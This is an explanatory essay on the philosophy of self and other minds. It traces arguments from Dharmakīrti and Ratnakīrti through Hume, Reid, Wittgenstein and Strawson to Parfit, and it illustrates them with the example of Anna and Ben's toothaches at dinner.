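Henkel suggests two ways out for Dharmakīrti. He could abandon the argument about blue and defend idealism with the arguments of Vasubandhu or his predecessor Dignāga, though these also have their critics. Or he could say that talk of Ben's anger describes Anna's states as having a cause beyond her awareness. Henkel thinks the second option is more promising but notes that it comes close to Berkeley's view. It also leaves very little of Ben, since his anger becomes an unknown cause of certain appearances in Anna, and describing it this way does not imply that the cause feels angry.

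Ratnakīrti also weakens the distinction between main and assisting causes, which Buddhists had used to tell a pupil's stream from his teacher's. He defines a main cause as one whose series ends when the series of its effect begins, as a lump of clay ends when the pot begins. By this definition, the pupil's confusion is the main cause of his understanding because it ends when he understands, while the teacher, who goes on as before, only assists. But in a passage translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ratnakīrti*, he says that people only imagine the difference between the two kinds of cause. A seed is the main cause of a sprout and also assists the soil in producing whatever the soil produces, but in reality it has all its effects through a single nature. If the separation of streams depends on the difference between main and assisting causes, people only imagine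 that separation too.

### One awareness

Ratnakīrti bases the *Refutation* on another of his works, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls *A Theory of Multifaceted Non-Dual Appearance*. In it he argues that whatever appears together is one. A white colour, a musical note, a sweet taste, a fragrance, a soft touch and a feeling of pleasure may all appear at the same moment, and they appear in a single awareness without parts. He reasons that if awareness had tiny parts, as matter was supposed to, each part would be aware only of itself, like people standing next to each other in a dark room, and no part would be aware of the whole scene. But we are aware of whole scenes, so awareness must be undivided.

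This answers the question of why Anna's seeing and tasting at one moment belong together, which Eltschinger and Ratié were surprised to find Dharmakīrti ignoring. The two experiences belong together because they appear together, and no self is needed to unite them.

The same test, however, seems to allow for Ben's mind after all. His toothache does not appear together with Anna's view of the table, so there could be two undivided awarenesses, each closed to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that one can read the *Refutation* as ruling this out. On this reading, nothing can exist outside the one awareness, so a second awareness cannot exist either. The dark room comparison fits this reading poorly, because the room contains several people even though they cannot see each other.

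### Why this is not the view that only Anna exists

The translator Yūichi Kajiyama called his 1965 English version of the *Refutation* *Buddhist Solipsism*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes Ratnakīrti as a solipsist, meaning that he thinks there is only one awareness. His view differs from the one that tempts Anna when she wonders whether Ben has ever felt anything, which is that she exists and he does not. Ratnakīrti thinks it is already a mistake to distinguish one person from another. If no boundary separates Anna's stream from Ben's, she has no separate mind that could be the only one. She has as much reason to doubt that she is a separate mind as to doubt that he is.

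Ratnakīrti's one awareness is not the self of the Upaniṣads either. It belongs to nobody, and since he holds that whatever exists lasts for the shortest possible time, it lacks the permanence that Yājñavalkya claimed for the ātman.

Ratnakīrti adds that he is describing how things are ultimately and doesn't mean to remove all doubt about other streams. At the everyday level, people go on believing in one another, just as they go on believing in tables despite his argument that there is no matter. Both beliefs rest on the same basic error, but people need them to live and act. This also gives him a reply to Katsura's worry about the bodhisattva, who has people to save as long as the everyday level lasts.

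Chakrabarti doubts that Ratnakīrti wanted to prove solipsism, and asks whom he could have been trying to convince. He thinks Ratnakīrti's purpose was to show that no inference to another mind can succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia's reading fits better with Ratnakīrti's own account of his aim, since he says that the proof that there are no other streams resembles his proof that awareness is undivided. He is therefore making a claim about what exists as well as criticizing the inference.

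Toothache raises a difficulty for this view. When Ben has a toothache at dinner with Anna, the one awareness includes the table, the soup and Ben's hand on his jaw. If it also includes the ache, it is odd that Anna doesn't feel it. If it doesn't, then on Ratnakīrti's principles there is no ache. He can reply that what Anna feels is a question for the everyday level, where there are two people. But an ache either appears or it doesn't, and there is no obvious way to answer at the ultimate level without implying either that everyone feels the ache or that it doesn't exist.

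The reasoning of the *Refutation* should also eliminate the past and the future, leaving a single moment, because yesterday's awareness does not appear in today's any more than Ben's appears in Anna's. Yet Ratnakīrti seems to have believed that moments of awareness follow one another as cause and effect. He held that to be real is to be able to produce an effect, so a real awareness must have one. In *A Proof of an Omniscient Being* he also describes a process that could not happen in a single moment, in which someone hears the Buddha's teachings, confirms them by reasoning, and concentrates on them repeatedly until she perceives their truth directly. He compares this to a lustful man's fantasies about a woman growing more and more vivid.

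According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is unclear from Ratnakīrti's writings whether he thought that people perceive these causal links or infer them. If they infer them, he allows an inference from something that appears to a cause that does not appear. Dharmakīrti could then ask why Anna may infer her own earlier states from their effects but not Ben's. This seems to be the weakest point in the *Refutation*. Śāntideva had challenged egoists in a similar way about their concern for their own future.

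### Knowing other minds and conceiving of them

Perrett (2017), in *Buddhist idealism and the problem of other minds*, concludes that Dharmakīrti is best understood as dealing with how we can know that there are other minds, and Ratnakīrti with how we can even conceive of them. This fits the two treatises well, except that Ratnakīrti's dilemma about absent minds is still about evidence. If his argument about the boundary works, however, better evidence would not help Anna, because she has no coherent idea of what it would be evidence for. Norman Malcolm objected to Mill on similar grounds.

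On Kachru's reading, Ratnakīrti noticed that we have two incommensurable conceptions of mind, one entirely first-personal and the other not, and that philosophers who try to refute solipsism directly obscure this. Anna can think of pain as *this*, the thing she feels, and then it seems there could be no pain that she does not feel. Or she can think of it as the state that makes people hold their jaws and ask for aspirin, and then Ben can be in pain just as she can. Dharmakīrti's proof begins with intentions that Anna finds in herself and ends with intentions that she knows only as the causes of what she sees and hears. If the two conceptions really are incommensurable, the proof ends up being about something other than what it began with. Kachru does not claim to know what Ratnakīrti wants us to conclude from this, and calls his own attempt to work it out inconclusive.

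Abhinavagupta thought that the two conceptions could be connected. He imagined someone who tries to sympathise with a friend but feels acutely that she does not share the friend's feeling. He argued that to notice this absence, she must already have some awareness of the feeling, just as a person who remembers an event is aware of it as no longer happening. His argument suggests that Anna can think of an ache that is not hers because she can notice that she lacks it.

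But the comparison with memory is imperfect, since Anna was present at the events she remembers and has never felt Ben's ache. Ratnakīrti could also say that the sense of something missing is another of her own states. Abhinavagupta concluded that the awareness in other people is one's own self, and that only their bodies and other outward circumstances make them seem separate. His example doesn't require that conclusion, because Anna only needs to be able to think of a feeling as someone else's, and she could do that even if she and Ben were as separate as Descartes supposed.

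Neither Dharmakīrti nor Ratnakīrti believed in a thinking substance, yet they argued about other minds much as Descartes's successors did. Two assumptions were enough to start the argument, and neither requires a self that owns mental events. Each mental event is directly present only within its own stream, and anyone outside the stream has to rely on speech and movement. Idealism made the problem more urgent but was not essential to it, because a realist also has to infer what other people feel from how they look and sound. Denying the self made the problem harder in one respect. Descartes had no proof that another person has a mind, but he could say that having one would mean there is a second thinking substance. Dharmakīrti had to prove that there is a second stream when Buddhists had not settled what makes one stream distinct from another, and Ratnakīrti attacked this point.

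## Hume's bundle and its critics, 1739 to 1959

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) published the first two books of *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739. He argued there that a mind is a collection of perceptions and that no self has them. Less than two years later he admitted that he could not explain what holds the collection together.

In *Of personal identity*, Hume argues against philosophers who thought that each of us is conscious at every moment of a single, lasting self. He held that every idea copies an earlier *impression*, a sensation or feeling as it first strikes the mind. The idea of a lasting self would need an impression that stays the same throughout a person's life, and he says there is none. When he looks inward, he reports, "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception". He finds heat or cold, love or hatred, pain or pleasure, but nothing that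 has them. In sound sleep he perceives nothing, and he says that during that time he may truly be said not to exist.

Hume allows, with some irony, that another man may find something simple and lasting in himself, in which case Hume can no longer reason with him. He then affirms that the rest of mankind are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions". Hume has looked into only his own mind, so he is generalising from a single case, as critics later accused Mill of doing.

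### Why a bundle seems to be one thing

Hume still has to explain why nearly everyone believes in a lasting self. He thinks watching one unchanging object feels much like following a series of closely related objects, because in both cases the mind moves along smoothly. People therefore take the series for a single thing, and when they notice the changes, they invent a soul or substance to hide them. They make a similar mistake about oaks, rivers and ships. Hume even allows that a parish can be said to have the same church after the brick one falls down and parishioners rebuild it in stone to a modern design.

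Resemblance and causation let the mind pass smoothly from one perception to the next. Memory supplies resemblance, because remembering something means forming an image that resembles it. Causation connects perceptions because impressions give rise to ideas, which give rise to further impressions. Hume compares the mind to a commonwealth that stays the same while its members, laws and constitution change. Causation also extends a person's identity beyond what he remembers. Hume notes that few people can say what they were thinking on 11 March 1719, but they do not conclude that they were someone else that day.

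While explaining resemblance, Hume asks his readers to suppose they could "see clearly into the breast of another" and watch the perceptions that make up his mind. If that person remembered much of his past, his perceptions would resemble one another, and the observers would come to see them as one continuing thing. Hume adds that the case is the same whether we consider ourselves or others. He therefore finds a second bundle conceivable, whereas Ratnakīrti had argued that the idea of another stream makes no sense.

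Hume assumes, however, that the perceptions being observed belong to the other man. If Anna could observe Ben's perceptions, she would form images that resembled them. Resemblance would then link some of her perceptions to Ben's, just as it links her memories to her own past perceptions.

### The confession

Hume repeats and extends his case against the self in the *Appendix* he published with the third book in 1740. He imagines a mind simpler than an oyster's, with only one perception, such as hunger. This mind contains nothing except the hunger, and he thinks that adding more perceptions would never produce a self.

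Hume then admits that, having "loosen'd" all our perceptions from one another, he cannot say what binds them together. He names two principles that he can neither give up nor reconcile. One is that any perception we can tell apart from the others exists separately from them, and the other is that we never find a real link between things that exist separately. There would be no difficulty, he says, if our perceptions belonged to something simple and individual, or if the mind perceived a real connection among them. As things are, he pleads "the privilege of a sceptic".

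The two principles do not contradict each other, so Hume must have thought they conflicted with something else he believed, but he did not say what. Siakel (2018), in *Hume's Appendix Problem and Associative Connections in the Treatise and Enquiry*, counts over thirty incompatible interpretations. Cottrell (2015), in *Minds, Composition, and Hume's Skepticism in the Appendix*, sorts most of them into two groups. Some hold that Hume had come to doubt his account of what actually makes perceptions into a mind, and others that he had come to doubt his account of why people *believe* they have a single, lasting mind. Siakel thinks Hume assumed that a mind needs something stronger than association to hold it together, and dropped the assumption in his *Enquiry* of 1748.

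### Two toothaches at nine o'clock

The American philosopher Don Garrett proposed in 1981 that Hume's theory cannot explain how two people have the same kind of experience at the same time. Yang (2018), in *Hume's Second Thoughts on Personal Identity*, sets out his diagnosis as six claims that Hume would accept but that cannot all be true. Two of them are the principles in the *Appendix*. The other four are roughly these:

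1. What makes a perception belong to a mind is either its causation and resemblance or a connection we can perceive between it and a substantial self.
2. Things that are exactly alike can differ in their causal roles only if they differ in place or time, unless we perceive a necessary connection between one of them and something else.
3. Many perceptions are not in any place.
4. Two exactly similar perceptions can occur in two minds at the same time, even if they are of the kind that has no place.

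Suppose that Anna also has a toothache, which begins at nine o'clock, when Ben's does, and feels exactly like his. A moment later Ben thinks that he should have kept his dental appointment. Hume must explain why that thought belongs in the same bundle as Ben's ache and not Anna's. Resemblance cannot explain this, because the two aches are exactly alike and so resemble the thought equally.

That leaves causation. For Hume, one thing causes another if it comes just before it and things of the first kind are regularly followed by things of the second. Ben's ache comes just before his thought, but so does Anna's. If aches like Ben's are regularly followed by regrets about dentists, so are aches like Anna's, since they are of the same kind. By this definition, Anna's ache is as much a cause of Ben's thought as Ben's own ache is.

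We can use location to match identical physical causes to their effects. If two identical matches flare at the same moment in two kitchens, each lights the stove beside it. But Hume thought that only perceptions of sight and touch have a position, and that sounds, smells and passions exist nowhere.

Anna may object that a toothache is in a tooth. *Hume's View of Body, Mental Substance, and Personal Identity* (Millican, 2025) describes a later version of Garrett's diagnosis that addresses this objection. In that version, even a perception of sight or touch has a position only relative to others in the same spatial scene. Ben's ache may be to the left of a tingle in his tongue, but it has no position relative to what Anna feels.

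Yang answers that Hume's second book treats a self as a compound of mind and body, so we can tell the two aches apart by the bodies they belong to. That works for anyone who starts from common sense, and Vasubandhu used the bodily senses in much the same way. Pears (2004), in *Hume's Recantation of His Theory of Personal Identity*, argues that Hume could not use this answer. Hume starts from what he finds in his mind and has to reason from there to the physical world, so he cannot rely on bodies to sort his perceptions.

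Pears asks what would distinguish a train of thought that stays in one mind from one that passes by telepathy into another. If a direct causal link were enough to put two thoughts in the same mind, telepathy between two minds would be impossible by definition. He also thinks Hume needed to explain why a particular ache could not have occurred in anyone else. Ask Philosopher's *P.F. Strawson's critique of Hume's bundle theory of the 'self'* (2017) compares a Humean mind to a flock that grows and shrinks as birds join or leave it. However, Ben's ache cannot move to Anna the way a bird can move to another flock.

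It is uncertain whether either problem was the one that troubled Hume. He wrote about what unites "our successive perceptions", which suggests a single mind over time, and he did not mention two people with the same pain. Garrett also objected to Pears that Hume shows no sign in the *Appendix* of worrying about the identity of particular perceptions. One of the remedies Hume wished for supports Garrett's diagnosis, because something simple to which perceptions belong would assign each ache to a mind.

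Whatever Hume had in mind, the two toothaches are a difficulty for his theory. Millican adds that Hume's explanation of the mistaken belief in a self also seems to presuppose separate bundles. Anna never counts Ben's perceptions as part of herself, because she is not aware of them. Her own perceptions must already be grouped in some way before she can mistake them for a lasting self.

### Sympathy

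Hume worried much less about whether other people have minds. Demeter (2025), in *Hume's methodological solipsism*, reads the *Treatise* as an attempt to explain the mind by analysing a single stream of experience. This reading fits the first book well, but in the second Hume takes other people for granted and explains how we come to share their feelings.

Hume, in *Of the love of fame*, calls this process *sympathy*. At dinner it would go as follows:

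1. Anna sees Ben wince and hears him complain, and from these effects she forms an idea of his pain. At this stage she thinks of the pain as his.
2. She always has a lively awareness of herself, and some of this liveliness passes to whatever is related to her. Ben is a human being like her, he is sitting nearby, and he is a friend.
3. The idea of his pain becomes so lively that it turns into an impression, and Anna feels a real distress of her own.

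Hume thinks people avoid this process when it hurts them. Men from good families who lose their money often prefer to do menial work among strangers. Their relatives may still despise them from a distance, and so may the strangers around them, but Hume thinks these two kinds of contempt never combine into the sharper kind that comes from relatives who live close by.

The second step seems to contradict the first book, because Hume says that an "impression of ourselves" is always present to us. Garrett, whom Yang quotes, replies that Hume means only the impressions and memories that make up the bundle.

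Sympathy explains why Anna minds about Ben's tooth, but it is no answer to a sceptic. Anna's first step is to generalise from her own case, as in Mill's later argument. Hume relies on the "great resemblance among all human creatures", which the sceptic doubts.

Sympathy also makes the bundling problem worse. When Anna sympathizes with Ben, his pain causes a similar feeling in her, so resemblance and causation, the two relations that are supposed to unite a mind, now hold between two minds. Yang quotes an earlier paper in which Pears complained that Hume's theory therefore cannot draw the boundary between minds "in the right place".

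Hume denies a lasting self, but he does not use this to argue that Anna should care about everyone equally. In his account she helps Ben because she feels for him, and she naturally feels less for people who are far away or unlike her. In the third book he says that people correct for this in their moral judgements by taking a common point of view, whereas Śāntideva wants to remove the partiality itself.

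### Reid's thinker

Thomas Reid, who had argued that Descartes's assumptions led to solipsism, thought Hume's conclusion was absurd. In his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he said that one might as well believe in treason without a traitor as in thought without a thinker. In his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), he wrote that he is not thought, action or feeling, but something that thinks, acts and suffers. He held that his thoughts change every moment while the self they belong to remains, and he was as sure of this as of what he remembered.

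Reid relied on a principle much like the one Descartes had used to infer a thinker from a thought. Hume had already rejected it because he held that whatever we can conceive separately can exist separately. Many philosophers think Hume went too far. Millican quotes John Cook, who said in 1968 that Hume ought to see no absurdity in Alice's remark about a grin without a cat.

Grammar does support Reid, since "is thinking" needs a subject. But that subject could be a living human body, or a different thing at each moment, so the principle alone does not establish one lasting thinker. Hume had said that his difficulty would disappear if perceptions belonged to something simple. Reid supplied such a thing but not the impression of it that Hume had demanded, because he held that the existence of a thinker is a first principle, which people accept without proof. He said the same about the intelligence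 of the people we talk to, so his answer to doubts about Ben's mind is that a sane person never needed an argument for it.

Reid may also have attacked a stronger claim than Hume made. Swain names Reid among the influential defenders of the traditional view that Hume was a sceptic about persons, whereas more recent interpreters think Hume was mainly attacking what philosophers say about the self. Yang similarly observes that Hume calls the simplicity and identity of the mind fictitious, but never the mind itself.

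### Hume and the Buddhists

The table compares Hume's view with those of Descartes and Buddhists such as Vasubandhu and Dharmakīrti, who replaced the self with a stream.

| | Descartes | Hume | Buddhist stream view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What a mind is** | A thinking substance without parts | A bundle of perceptions | A series of momentary mental events |
| **What unites it** | One substance has all the thoughts | Resemblance and causation, which make the bundle seem to be one thing | Each event arises from earlier events in the series |
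| **What separates it from others** | Each mind is a different substance | Nothing that Hume could identify | Separate lines of causes, which Buddhists define in different ways |
| **How others are known** | By judging from speech and varied action | By inference from outward signs, which sympathy turns into feeling | By inference from speech and action, or directly by trained mind-readers |

Hume wanted to explain how people form beliefs, and he treated the belief in a lasting self as a natural product of the imagination. The Buddhists treated the same belief as one of the main causes of suffering, which they wanted to end.

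Hume and the Buddhist discourses differ on whether practice can permanently end the belief in a self. Hume says that we can correct the mistake by reflection but "cannot long sustain our philosophy", because the bias of the imagination soon returns. At the end of Book 1 of the *Treatise*, he writes that after dinner and a game of backgammon with friends, his speculations seem cold and strained. In the Buddhist discourses, the monk Sāriputta has lost the habit of thinking in terms of "I" and "mine" for good, after long training.

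Hume and some Buddhist philosophers also disagree about causation, and this affects the bundling problem. Hume found nothing in causation except one kind of thing regularly following another and the mind's habit of expecting it. For Vasubandhu and Dharmakīrti, a particular event really produces the next one. They could therefore say that Ben's ache, and not Anna's, produced Ben's thought about the dentist, even if nobody could tell this from the order of events. Hume would ask where they had observed this production. They would also have to explain why an event is linked more closely to its successor than to the events it affects in other people, which Vasubandhu never fully did. Madhyamaka philosophers, who denied that causes have a power of their own, were closer to Hume and had less of an answer to him.

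Hume and the Buddha also disagreed about death. Hume thought that once death had removed all his perceptions, he would be "entirely annihilated". The Buddha called this kind of view annihilationism and believed that the series continues in another life.

The American psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested in 2009 that Hume might have heard of Buddhist ideas. Hume wrote much of the *Treatise* between 1735 and 1737 at La Flèche in France, a town with a large Jesuit college. One of the Jesuits living there, Charles François Dolu, had been to Siam in the 1680s. He had also met Ippolito Desideri, a missionary who had studied Buddhist philosophy in Tibet and who visited the college in 1727. Hume talked to Jesuits there and later described an argument with one of them about miracles.

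This shows that Hume had an opportunity to learn about Buddhism from Dolu, but nobody has found evidence that they discussed it or even met. Hume's argument also begins from the principle that ideas copy impressions, which he developed from Locke and Berkeley. The hypothesis of Buddhist influence is unproven, and the similarity can be explained without it.

### "It thinks"

Lichtenberg wrote in a notebook in the 1790s that we should say "it thinks" instead of "I think". He added that assuming an "I" is a practical requirement. This is close to the Buddhist view that the word "I" is useful but does not name a lasting owner.

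The English philosopher Bernard Williams later explained why Lichtenberg's suggestion fails if taken literally. If it is thundering and raining, we can't tell whether there is one storm or two until we know where. Similarly, "it is aching, and it is worrying about the bill" leaves open whether one person is doing both. Something must group thoughts as place groups weather, and Hume's perceptions, which have no location, lack it.

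Ludwig Wittgenstein, an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge, took up the idea around 1930. He imagined a language centred on a despot. When the despot has a toothache, people say "There is toothache." When someone else, Ben, has one, they say that Ben is behaving as the despot does when there is toothache. Anyone could be at the centre, and people could express the same things in every version of the language. A language centred on Anna seems especially apt to her, but she cannot state in any of these languages what is special about it.

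A few years later, in lectures that his students circulated as the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein compared saying "I have a toothache" to moaning. Anna may mistake someone else's arm for hers in a tangle of limbs, but she cannot feel a toothache and be wrong about who feels it. He concluded that "I" does not pick out a person in this use. A Buddhist could welcome this, since a word that does not pick anyone out gives no reason to believe that the toothache has an owner. But Ben can say "Anna has a toothache" and report the same fact that she does, so her sentence must also be about a particular person.

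### Strawson on persons

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson built his objection on this connection. In the third chapter of *Individuals* (1959), he discusses a view he calls "no-ownership" and thinks Wittgenstein may once have held. Its defender starts from the fact that each person's experiences depend on one body. For example, Ben sees only when his own eyelids are open, and he feels pain when something happens to his own tooth.

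Strawson agrees that a person's experiences need not have depended on a single body. He imagines someone who sees only if the eyes of one body are open, from the place where a second body stands, and in the direction a third body's head is turned. A defender of the no-ownership view lets us call a pain Ben's if it depends on Ben's body, but thinks philosophers go wrong when they add a self that owns the pain in some deeper way. The defender argues that a thing can have an owner only if it could have had a different one, and Ben's pain could not have been anyone else's.

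Strawson asks the defender to state the fact he started from. Suppose Ben says, "All my experiences depend on this body."

- If he leaves out "my", he says that all experiences depend on his body, which is false because Anna's don't.
- If "my experiences" means "the experiences that depend on this body", he says only that what depends on this body depends on it.
- To say something that is true but might have been false, he has to use "my" in the sense he wanted to abolish.

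Strawson concludes that we can pick out particular experiences only as the experiences of identified persons. He therefore thinks Hume was wrong to start with perceptions and look for what ties them together. Strawson says that Hume looked in vain because nothing can unite a mind unless something also distinguishes it from other minds. Hume's theory fails in the case of the two toothaches because it provides no such distinction.

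Strawson next argues that Anna can ascribe pains to herself only if she can also ascribe them to others, a claim that bears directly on the other-minds problem. When Anna says "I am in pain", she is saying which person is in pain, and this makes sense only if there are other people of whom she could say the same, truly or falsely. She must be able to pick these others out, which she could not do if they were Cartesian minds. Describing one as "the mind that is related to that body as I am related to mine" would not help, because the description already uses the idea of herself as one subject among several. Strawson concludes that subjects of experience must be things that can have both a weight and a toothache, which he calls *persons*. He calls the concept of a person "primitive", meaning that we cannot build it out of separate concepts of a mind and a body.

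Strawson concludes that Anna cannot begin with a concept of pain drawn only from her own case and then extend it to Ben, as Mill supposed. In the right circumstances, Ben's wince is an adequate reason for saying that he is in pain, not just a sign she has learned to correlate with something hidden, because the word "pain" covers both what Ben feels and what Anna can see. Strawson thinks the sceptic uses the concept of an experience of her own while rejecting a condition for having that concept, and he does not claim to answer her on her own terms.

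A. J. Ayer objected in 1963 with the case of a child who grows up among lifelike machines and learns to talk from a recorded voice. The child could learn to say that it and the machines were in pain, although nothing around it felt anything. This is compatible with Strawson's condition, which requires only that the child be *able* to ascribe pain to others. If his argument works, Anna must have the idea of Ben's being in pain, but she may still be wrong every time she applies it. The argument is therefore a good reply to Ratnakīrti's claim that the idea of another mind makes no sense, but a weaker one to someone who only asks for evidence of other minds.

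### Do the Buddhists need persons?

Strawson described his work as "descriptive metaphysics", an account of how people think about the world rather than a proposal for thinking about it better. Most Buddhists could accept much of it as conventional truth. The name "Nāgasena", like Strawson's word "person", covers both a body and mental events. The Vātsīputrīyas, Buddhists who believed that persons were real, might have seen Strawson as an ally.

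Vasubandhu and Strawson disagree over where the thought "I" comes from. If it is an inborn habit, as Vasubandhu believed, a newborn could have the sense of "I" before it could think of anyone else as a subject. Vasubandhu might reply that a baby has only a crude feeling of self, while Strawson is describing the ability to make judgements about oneself, which may well come later and depend on other people.

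The conflict is sharper at the level of ultimate truth, where Vasubandhu wants to describe a painful feeling and its causes without mentioning a person. He cannot do this if we can pick out the feeling only as Ben's or Anna's. But how we pick something out may tell us little about what it is. Seismologists may identify an earthquake by the city it destroyed, yet the earthquake could have happened without the city. Vasubandhu could say that we identify the pain through Ben for convenience, although in reality it depends only on a tooth, a sense faculty and earlier mental events. He would still need to explain which mental events go with the pain, which is the problem of the two toothaches again.

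Strawson's argument is less of a problem for Madhyamaka philosophers because they hold that pains are no more ultimately real than persons. They can agree that we identify pains through persons, and add that we identify persons through their bodies, feelings and thoughts. Śāntideva's comparison of self and other to the two banks of a river also resembles Strawson's claim that Anna can say "I" only if she can think of Ben as somebody too. But a Mādhyamika who accepts Strawson's view can no longer use Śāntideva's argument that suffering has no owner, since every toothache Anna can pick out already belongs to somebody.

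## From Parfit to the present: is there a subject left to divide minds?

Strawson thought that Anna can pick out a toothache only as some person's toothache. Derek Parfit (1942–2017) accepted that people ascribe experiences to persons, but argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person's existence just involves a brain and a body, a series of actions, and various related physical and mental events. He called this the *Reductionist View*. He thought most people believe, without noticing it, that there is also a further fact about who they are, which must be all or nothing. A Cartesian self would supply such a fact, but Parfit found no evidence that such a self exists.

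### One person with two streams

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Parfit describes a patient who held a pipe, out of sight, in the left hand and tried to write down what it was. The hand slowly wrote the letters P and I. The other half of the brain, which had not felt the pipe, then seems to have guessed and finished the word as "PENCIL". The half that had felt the pipe took over again, crossed out the last five letters and drew a pipe.

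Parfit imagines that he can divide his own mind in this way by raising an eyebrow. He has fifteen minutes left in a physics exam and can't decide between two ways of answering the last question, so he divides his mind for ten minutes and tries both. In one stream of consciousness he works with his right hand. He can see his left hand writing, but he has to look to find out how the other calculation is going, just as he would with another candidate's paper. When he reunites his mind, he seems to remember doing both calculations, each without being aware of the other.

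The gap between Anna and Ben at the dinner table exists here within one person. Each half of Parfit's mind learns about the other from what a hand does, which is roughly how Anna learns about Ben. So private access requires separate streams of consciousness, but not a separate person for each stream.

The exam also counts against the idea that experiences belong together because one person has them. In one stream Parfit is thinking about a calculation, feeling cramp in his hand and hearing a neighbour's squeaky pen. If these were united only by being his, the thoughts in the other stream would be united with them too, since those are also his. One could say that each stream has its own subject, but at least one of these subjects would not be Parfit, and it is hard to say what it would be. He prefers to say there is a single state of awareness of the thought, the cramp and the squeak. He admits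 that in one sense this only redescribes their unity, but he thinks nothing deeper needs explaining. Ratnakīrti had similarly held that whatever appears together is one.

Strawson therefore can't always distinguish two exactly similar experiences by the person who has them. Both halves of Parfit's divided mind might feel the same panic about the time, and there would be two panics but only one person. Parfit instead holds that a mental event belongs to a life because of its relations to the other events in that life. Physicists now think of an event's position in a similar way, as a matter of its relations to other events, whereas Newton thought it depended on where the event falls in absolute space and time. Since Parfit includes physical events, he can say, as Hume could not, that Ben's ache goes with Ben's regret about the dentist because one brain produces both.

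### A double success

Parfit had argued as early as 1971 that identity is not what matters in survival. In the 1984 version of his main example, he is one of three identical triplets. His body is fatally injured, and so are his brothers' brains. Surgeons transplant half of his brain into each brother's body, on the assumption that either half can do the work of the whole. Two people wake up. Each remembers Parfit's life, has his character and believes that he is Parfit. Parfit considers what could have happened to him:

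1. *He has died.* But people have survived with half a brain, so he would have survived if only one of the transplants had worked. He asks how "a double success" could be a failure.
2. *He is one of the two.* But they are exactly alike at first, so nothing could make him one and not the other.
3. *He is both.* But the two could live at opposite ends of the earth, meet years later and play tennis as strangers. It would be absurd to say that a single person was playing against himself.

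He concludes that the question is *empty*, because the answers are only different descriptions of the same outcome. When the French Socialist Party split in 1881, people could know everything that had happened without deciding whether the old party still existed. Parfit thinks the best description of his own case is that he is neither survivor. But he does not think this is like death, because his relation to each survivor contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. It fails to be identity only because it holds twice, and "two does not equal zero". He therefore thinks that what matters is *Relation R* rather than identity. Relation R consists of direct links of memory, intention and character, and overlapping chains of such links. He thinks it hardly matters what causes the links.

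The example also bears on what makes two minds separate. The survivors share a past, so their histories before the operation do not distinguish them. If we define a stream by tracing each conscious event back to its immediate predecessor, as a follower of Vasubandhu could, both survivors trace back to the same five-year-old. They are two because, from the operation onwards, no state of awareness includes the experiences of both, and neither brain directly affects the other. Minds could therefore become separate at a particular time, and they could also reunite, as they do after ten minutes in the physics exam. A Cartesian has to say which survivor received the soul, but nobody, including the survivors, could ever find out.

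### The glass tunnel

Parfit found his conclusion liberating. While he believed in the further fact, his life seemed like a glass tunnel through which he was moving faster every year, with darkness at the end. When he changed his view, the walls disappeared: "I now live in the open air." He still sees a difference between his life and the lives of others, but a smaller one, and other people are closer. He cares less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of others.

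The arguments support the first of these changes better than the second. If no further fact will make tomorrow's sufferer *him*, Parfit loses one reason for special concern about tomorrow. He recommends thinking only that some future suffering will be connected in certain ways with his present experiences, which seems to him less bad than thinking that he will suffer. But losing a reason to care about himself does not give him a reason to care about strangers, as Harris pointed out about Śāntideva. Parfit calls his remarks a report of psychological effects and allows that others may react differently. Feeling closer to other people also does not let him know their minds, since he would still have to ask Ben whether Ben's tooth hurt.

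The American philosopher Thomas Nagel said that it is psychologically impossible to believe a view like Parfit's. Parfit replies that the Buddha thought it very hard but possible, and that his own experience has shown the Buddha to be right. He still expects to have doubts, like someone who feels afraid at a skyscraper window while knowing he is safe. In an appendix called "Buddha's View", he collects passages in which Nāgasena says that his name is only a name, Vajirā denies that there is a being, and Vasubandhu explains what "Caitra remembers" means.

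Parfit and the Buddhists disagree about what would count as evidence for a self. Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism*, notes that Parfit rejected the self but thought strong evidence of reincarnation would have supported it. Buddhists believed in rebirth and still denied the self, as Nāgasena did when he compared rebirth to lighting one lamp from another. Buddhists also trained for years to change how they felt, whereas Parfit reviewed his arguments, which he said could stun his concern for his future "for a while".

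Parfit (1999), in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, withdrew one of his more Buddhist-sounding claims, that we could fully describe reality without saying that people exist. Quassim Cassam had shown that the claim fails for thoughts about oneself. We cannot fully describe Ben's thought "I should have gone to the dentist" without saying that it is about Ben. Parfit answered that this does not make a person a separate thing. To describe the thought "that is my audio system", we have to mention the system, although it is nothing more than its components working together.

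Parfit also imagined beings like us who have no concept of a subject. They think of experiences as occurring, but not as belonging to anybody. He was inclined to say that they would understand themselves no worse than we do. But he allows that they would recognise connected sequences of thoughts and experiences, each closely related to one body, so at the dinner table they would count two sequences. They would still need some way of finding out what was going on in the other sequence.

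### Ordinary concern without a deep self

Mark Johnston, a philosopher at Princeton, agrees that there are no Cartesian selves but thinks this changes much less than Parfit supposed. People do not look after their teeth, their children or their friends because they believe each person has a soul, so they need not stop when they learn that there are no souls. In *Reasons and Reductionism* (1992), he writes that the everyday world is not an illusion just because many of its boundaries follow our deepest practical concerns rather than nature's own divisions. If those concerns survive criticism, he says, the boundaries are as deep "as anything ever gets".

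Johnston thinks Parfit tacitly relies on the principle that if one fact consists in others, only those others can matter. He answers that if everything consists in facts about particles, and particles do not matter in themselves, this principle would imply that nothing matters. A painting can be valuable even though the paint and canvas have little value of their own. He thinks being the same person can matter in the same way.

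Parfit replied by limiting the principle to cases in which the higher-level fact is only a new description of the others. Someone who knows about every tree on a hill learns nothing more from hearing that there is a copse there. Similarly, if an oracle told Anna everything about her physical and psychological continuity over the next ten years, it would tell her nothing new by adding that she would survive. But a complete list of her particles would leave out a great deal about her. Johnston objected that we can't discover that persons are like copses just by reflecting on the concept of a person. Whether there are souls is a question about the world, and Parfit himself had treated it as one. Hidalgo thinks Johnston's argument is stronger. If so, Parfit hasn't proved that identity can't matter in itself, though Johnston's painting doesn't prove that it does.

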